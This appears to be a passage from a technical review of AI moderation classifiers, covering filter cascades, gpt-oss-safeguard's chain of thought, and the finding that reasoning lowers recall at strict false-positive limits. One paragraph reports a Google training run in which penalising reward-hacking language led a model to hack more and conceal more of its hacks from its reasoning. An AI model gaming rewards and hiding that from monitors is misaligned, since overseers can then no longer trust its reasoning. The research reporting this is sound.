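| | Violations | Acceptable posts |
|---|---:|---:|
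| Uploaded | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Passed to the reasoning model | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Flagged by the reasoning model | 8,550 | 990 |

The reasoning model classifies only 59,000 posts, or 5.9% of the total. If it uses 100 times as much computation per post as the filter, the two together use 6.9% of the computation needed to run the reasoning model on everything. The filter alone would have a precision of 16%, and the combination would reach 90%. In practice the reasoning model would probably make more mistakes than this, because the acceptable posts that the filter flags are those that look most like violations.

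The 500 violations that the filter misses never reach the reasoning model, so overall recall is 85.5% and cannot exceed 95% even if that model makes no errors. OpenAI therefore chooses filters with high recall.

The filter can also cancel out the benefit of an editable policy. If the game forum adds a rule against explaining how cheats avoid detection, but its filter was trained only to find links to cheating software, the reasoning model will rarely see the posts that the new rule covers. OpenAI partly avoids this for biology and self-harm, because its filters there only detect the subject, and Safety Reasoner then judges the content. OpenAI can therefore change a rule within either subject without a new filter, but it would still need one for a new subject.

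When a delay would annoy users, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously. The user gets the content immediately, and OpenAI can step in later if the check finds a problem. For a new product, OpenAI often starts with stricter policies and more computation, then adjusts the policies as it learns the risks.

### The chain of thought as an audit record

gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought gives a moderation team something to inspect when a decision looks wrong. OpenAI says that it put no direct optimisation pressure on this text, meaning that it did not reward or penalise what the model wrote there. A reward on the label can still shape the reasoning indirectly.

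OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning may contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was given. For example, the model might excuse a post under an exception for satire that the operator never wrote. OpenAI intends the raw reasoning for developers and safety staff, not for general users, so a platform that wants to explain a removal to the person who posted should write the explanation separately.

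Developers could respond by rewarding accurate reasoning, as BLM-Guard's critic and Meta's policy score do, but the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it decides. Something similar happened by accident at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

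Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) reproduces the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair count of actual hacks, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, became 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

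The effect may be weaker in a classifier, because Google's penalty discouraged the model from admitting to something, whereas a moderation critic rewards it for applying the right rule. But a team that rewards the reasoning can no longer treat better-looking reasoning as independent evidence of better decisions. It would need to test the decisions separately, for instance by removing the rule the model cites and classifying the post again several times. If the label never changes and no other rule covers the post, the cited rule was probably not the reason for the label.

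Majumdar and colleagues found that the rules a model cites carry some information. They asked Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 to justify their labels with excerpts from Bluesky's policy, then compared how often the two models cited each rule. The rank correlation was 0.82 when the models gave the same label and 0.58 when they disagreed. For posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. A policy team could use such a pattern to find the rules that need rewriting, even if the citations don't describe how the models reached their decisions.

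Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision each time the models disagreed. The researchers' agreement with each other was only fair (kappa of 0.27), and on posts that one model labeled rude and the other safe, they preferred the same decision just 40% of the time.

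## Reasoning and recall when false alarms must be rare

A reasoning model placed behind a fast filter decides which posts a platform flags, so it has to keep false alarms rare. Chegini and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning first usually made models more accurate, but led them to catch fewer violations when the false positive rate had to stay at or below 1%.

The study tested eleven models on two text tasks. In safety detection, the model decides whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply is harmful. In hallucination detection, it decides whether reference documents support a chatbot's answer. Five of the models were standard Llama and Qwen models, which the researchers prompted either to reason or to answer directly. Three were reasoning models, including QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. To switch off their reasoning, the researchers put an empty reasoning block in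 the prompt. The other three were fine-tuned classifiers: an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that Chegini's team trained on GuardReasoner's examples of written reasoning, and two published hallucination detectors, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B.

### Higher accuracy, lower recall

The researchers calculated each score from the probabilities of the two label tokens, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe", which they read after the chain of thought if there was one. The default threshold is 0.5. For the stricter test, they raised it until the model wrongly flagged at most 1% of the acceptable items. These are some of the averages:

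| Model | Task | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning | Recall at 1%, direct |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | Safety | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Safety | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Lynx-8B | Hallucination | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Hallucination | 83.8% | 81.7% | 32.6% | 51.0% |
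| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but lowered recall at 1% in all 19. The result for Lynx-70B on a dataset of financial questions is less reliable because its recall figures are identical to Lynx-8B's, probably due to a copying error.

The most extreme case was XSTest, where the fine-tuned safety model judged chatbot replies. With reasoning, it caught 97.4% of the harmful replies at the default threshold but none at a 1% false positive rate. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at that same false positive rate.

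Allowing more false alarms favours reasoning, but the limit at which reasoning starts to help depends on the task. In hallucination detection, QwQ-32B did about equally well with and without reasoning when false alarms were limited to 3%, and better with reasoning at 5%. In safety detection, the fine-tuned model still did worse with reasoning at 5%, with a recall of 46.0% compared with 62.6% without it.

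Some of the accuracy gain also came from the choice of threshold. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, the fine-tuned model was right 81.4% of the time with reasoning and 66.6% without. Yet its scores ranked items better without reasoning, with a randomly chosen harmful item outscoring a randomly chosen safe one 95.0% of the time, compared with 92.1% after reasoning. Judging by the other published figures, about 31% of that dataset is harmful, so raising the threshold to give a 5% false positive rate would have brought accuracy without reasoning to about 89%. For Lynx-8B, however, reasoning improved both ranking and accuracy, so the threshold does not explain all of its gain.

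Other work also casts doubt on the accuracy gain. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking modes of Gemini, Claude and GPT models at a threshold of 0.5. The non-thinking mode had the higher F1 every time, but the reasoning budgets were small.

### A day with one million items

Suppose a platform receives a million items a day, 1% of which are violations, and its classifier has the average error rates of the fine-tuned safety model. The last two rows use recall at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which Chegini's team also measured.

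| Setting | Violations caught | Acceptable items flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning, default threshold | 7,690 | 151,470 | 4.8% |
| Reasoning, 1% false positives | 1,380 | 9,900 | 12.2% |
| Direct, 1% false positives | 4,000 | 9,900 | 28.8% |
| Reasoning, 0.1% false positives | 370 | 990 | 27.2% |
| Direct, 0.1% false positives | 1,980 | 990 | 66.7% |

At the default threshold, the model catches most violations, but moderators would have to look through about 20 acceptable items for each violation. At a 1% false alarm rate, the model catches almost three times as many violations without reasoning as with it, for the same number of false alarms.

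Recall on a real platform would differ from these rates, which are averages over nine benchmarks with a separate threshold for each. A platform has to set its threshold in advance for mixed traffic. The 0.1% rows are especially rough because, on a benchmark with a few hundred acceptable items, 0.1% means no false alarms.

Mislabelled items also matter more when the limit on false alarms is strict. If the limit is 1% and 1% of the items labelled safe are really harmful, a classifier that correctly flags those items with high confidence will reach the limit on them alone. Some of the lost recall may therefore come from bad labels, and the effect would be largest for highly confident models.

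### How confidence in a wrong answer climbs

To find out why recall fell, Chegini and colleagues stopped the model after each token of its reasoning, appended the answer field and read the label probabilities. In one example, a standard Llama model gave a harmless prompt a 9% chance of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. The average over all false positives rose in the same way, in both the standard and fine-tuned models.

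These averages include only items the model ended up flagging wrongly, so their final scores had to exceed 50%. But that alone does not explain why they came so close to 100%. In the fine-tuned safety model, most scores after reasoning were below 0.1 or above 0.9, while direct scores, including many of the wrong ones, were often between 0.3 and 0.7.

Reasoning does correct mistakes. The standard eight-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453 false alarms. But if the remaining false alarms score as high as the real violations, no threshold can separate the two.

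A simple calculation shows how much this can cost. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, an operator could reduce false alarms only by discarding flags at random. With a default recall of R₀ and a default false positive rate of F₀, recall at a lower rate α would be

$$R(\alpha) = R_0 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{F_0}.$$

For the fine-tuned safety model, that is 76.9% × 1/15.3, or 5.0%. The measured 13.8% is higher, so the scores after reasoning still contain some useful differences, but not many. Temperature scaling cannot help, because it doesn't change the order of the scores, and recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on that order. QwQ-32B still gave extreme scores to more safe items after reasoning on a log-odds scale, which keeps apart scores such as 0.999 and 0.99999, so rounding is not the whole problem.

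Researchers have seen the same narrowing in language models that grade or judge texts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that a chain of thought often narrowed the distribution of scores and leaving it out often improved the judgments. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the verdict a judge gave after written reasoning had a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses.

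In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested an explanation using models that take images. By the end of its reasoning, a model has usually written down its conclusion. The answer is then easy to predict from the preceding text, whether or not it is correct, so the token probability mainly measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. They took 3,900 questions about photographs for which Qwen3-VL-8B had mentioned its answer while reasoning, masked each mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They then measured how well the probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

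| Text before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---:|
| No reasoning | 0.50 |
| Full reasoning | 0.14 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.48 |
| Reasoning with random words masked | 0.21 |

Masking the answer restored nearly all of the lost quality, which strongly supports their explanation. Longer chains went with lower confidence, so length was not the cause. Masking requires knowing which words state the answer. This is easy for "two inches" but harder for a moderation decision, where the whole argument may imply "hateful" without using the word.

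### Where reasoning still won

The main exception in Chegini's study is CovidQA, a set of questions and answers about Covid-19. At a 1% false positive rate, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of the unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. K2-Think, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and the two larger Qwen2.5 models also did far better with reasoning. The fine-tuned Lynx models did not, and Lynx-8B's recall fell from 68.8% without reasoning to 57.4% with it.

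Chegini and colleagues attribute QwQ-32B's result to its low default false positive rate on this dataset, 2.4%. Lowering that rate to 1% means removing few flags, so extreme scores do less damage. A reasoning model that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of acceptable items by default would not need a stricter threshold. The important factor for a moderation team is therefore how far the default rate is from the rate it can tolerate.

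Chegini and colleagues changed "Can Hurt Recall" in the title to "Hurts Recall" for the version published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. The CovidQA results fit the earlier wording better.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An operator without access to token probabilities can ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Chegini's team compared the two kinds of score for QwQ-32B on the safety benchmarks, using the same prompt for both. This is the average recall at a 1% false positive rate:

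| Score | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label-token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the stated scores, and after reasoning the two methods were almost level on average. But on three of the nine benchmarks, stated confidence caught nothing at a 1% false positive rate, with or without reasoning. The two scores ranked items similarly, with an average correlation above 0.8, so the failure probably comes from the small set of numbers that models tend to output. If a model outputs "unsafe, 95" for about 4% of the acceptable items and never outputs a higher score, a threshold of 95 gives a false positive rate of about 4%, and any higher threshold flags nothing.

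The prompt affected recall too. When it also asked for a confidence number, QwQ-32B with reasoning had a recall of 16.8% based on its token probabilities, about twice the 8.1% in the main experiment.

### Two partial remedies

The better remedy was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. Suppose two posts both score 0.99 with reasoning, but 0.9 and 0.4 without it. Their averages are 0.945 and 0.695, so the averaged score separates them.

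On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. Averaging helped less on safety. For Qwen2.5-14B, it kept nearly all of the accuracy gained by reasoning and raised recall to 33.9%, compared with 32.6% for direct answers. For Qwen2.5-32B, recall was 33.0%, three points lower than with direct answers. Averaging also takes slightly more compute than reasoning alone, because the model has to answer directly as well. Chegini and colleagues give no averaged results for their fine-tuned safety model, whose recall had fallen the most with reasoning.

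The other remedy was to instruct the models to answer "unsafe" only when they were at least a given percentage certain. At 90%, recall on ToxicChat when the models reasoned first rose from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction affected direct answers less, but they were still better overall.

### Can better calibration go with worse recall?

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. Across six reasoning models and six sets of questions, the reasoning model was better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the expected calibration error was 12.9% for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.2% for the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, although their accuracy was almost the same. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning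 unfolded, and worsened when the researchers removed the parts where the model considered alternatives or backtracked.

The study measured stated confidence, a type of score that reasoning also improved for QwQ-32B. Its non-reasoning models also wrote a chain of thought before answering, so the study compared long, exploratory reasoning with ordinary chains of thought rather than with direct answers. The count of 33 may need correcting, because the published results for QwQ and Qwen3's thinking mode are identical to the last digit.

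A perfectly calibrated classifier can still have zero recall at a 1% false positive rate. For example, a classifier might score 500 violating and 500 acceptable posts. It gives 500 posts a score of 0.9, and 450 of them are violations. It gives the other 500 a score of 0.1, and 50 of them are violations. Its calibration error is zero. But any threshold between the two scores flags 50 of the 500 acceptable posts, which is a 10% false positive rate, and a higher threshold flags nothing, so recall at 1% is zero. Calibration error is an average over all posts, while recall at 1% depends on how the violations' scores compare with those of the few highest-scoring acceptable posts.

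Studies of average calibration also disagree. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that four commercial and open reasoning models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and became more overconfident when they reasoned longer. Asking a second model to look for flaws in the reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that larger reasoning budgets could raise confidence faster than accuracy, though mainly in small models and on questions designed to mislead.

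Training a model's confidence estimates might help. *CALIBER* (2026) has a model estimate its confidence before and after reasoning, and trains each estimate towards a target suited to the information available at that point. This improved calibration on mathematics and question answering with little loss of performance. Those tests provide little evidence about performance at strict false positive rates, and the entropy reward used for hateful memes left that classifier almost completely certain.

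### Replications, with text and with images

Two 2026 papers by Dongbin Na repeat the test at a 1% false positive rate with guard models already used as research baselines. The one on text, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a 395-million-parameter encoder on GuardReasoner's examples with the reasoning removed. At that rate, the encoder caught 44.8% of harmful items, while a reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The two models have different architectures, so the gap is not due to reasoning alone. A narrower experiment trained the same Llama model with and without written reasoning and found practically the same F1 (81.4%), but it has no results at a 1% false positive rate.

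Na also disputes that the model reaches its verdict while reasoning. A simple probe of the reasoning guard's internal activations gave the same confidence in "harmful", about 0.67, early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is set before the guard writes anything. Chegini's team saw confidence rise even in a model fine-tuned on the same examples, but they looked only at false positives and measured the probability of the label. A leaning might appear in the activations before it appears in the label probabilities.

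The closest multimodal replication is *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), which tested the three-billion-parameter GuardReasoner-VL and found 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. At a 1% false positive rate, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall, which confirms that a multimodal reasoning guard can fail at strict limits. The paper gives no matching figure for its own direct classifier, ResponseGuard, so it doesn't show that a direct classifier would do better.

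ResponseGuard, a two-billion-parameter model, is well calibrated, with a calibration error of 4.3%. When it abstained on the half of the items it was least sure about, its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Its F1 was slightly higher than GuardReasoner-VL's on replies (77.3% against 76.6%) but lower on prompts (75.9% against 78.7%), mostly because of images. Direct classification can also raise many false alarms. When ResponseGuard checked a chatbot's answers sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones.

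Welch and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence on images, though it concerns pet breeds rather than moderation. The table uses the same ranking scale as before. In the last column, confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

| How Qwen3-VL-8B answered | Accuracy | Ranking by token probability | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Directly | 79.3% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
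| With a chain-of-thought prompt | 76.2% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Reasoning-trained version | 77.2% | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Reasoning made the model slightly less accurate and made its confidence scores much worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones. A good threshold would be hard to find for a classifier with such scores, although this result does not measure recall at a fixed false positive rate. Meta's moderation system, for example, depends on such a threshold, which Liu and colleagues choose on validation data so that the model meets a target for precision or recall.

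### One chain or several

A score read after one chain of thought misses part of the model's uncertainty, because another chain might lead to a different label. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a label's average probability over all the chains the model might write, weighted by how likely each chain is, from the probability the model gives without thinking. Suppose seven out of ten chains about a meme lead to "hateful" with 99% confidence and the other three lead to "not hateful" with 99% confidence. The average probability of "hateful" is about 70%, but Chegini's method would record either 99% or 1%, depending on which chain the model wrote.

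Averaging over several sampled chains would recover the 70%. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses such an average to choose answers, and the same average could serve as a classifier's score. Welch's results on agreement are encouraging for mathematics. The ranking score on MathVista rose from 0.35 with direct answers to 0.68 with reasoning. But on pets, agreement among reasoned answers was a much poorer guide than the token probability of a single direct answer.

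Averaging scores over several reasoning chains helps only if the chains disagree. When Na sampled GuardReasoner-VL's reasoning five times, two chains for the same item gave different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Averaging might therefore help somewhat more with images, but an acceptable picture that the model flags in every chain would still score as high as a real violation. With ten chains and nearly all scores at 0 or 1, there are only about eleven distinct averages from which to choose a threshold.

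A majority vote discards even those differences. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) sampled a multimodal model eight times on each of 910 recorded attempts at web tasks. Voting did not improve the model's evaluations because it leaned towards approving the attempts, but treating the share of positive verdicts as a probability and calibrating it did help. A moderation team could do the same by generating eight chains per item instead of one, but neither Chegini nor Na measured recall at a 1% false-alarm rate with averaged chains.
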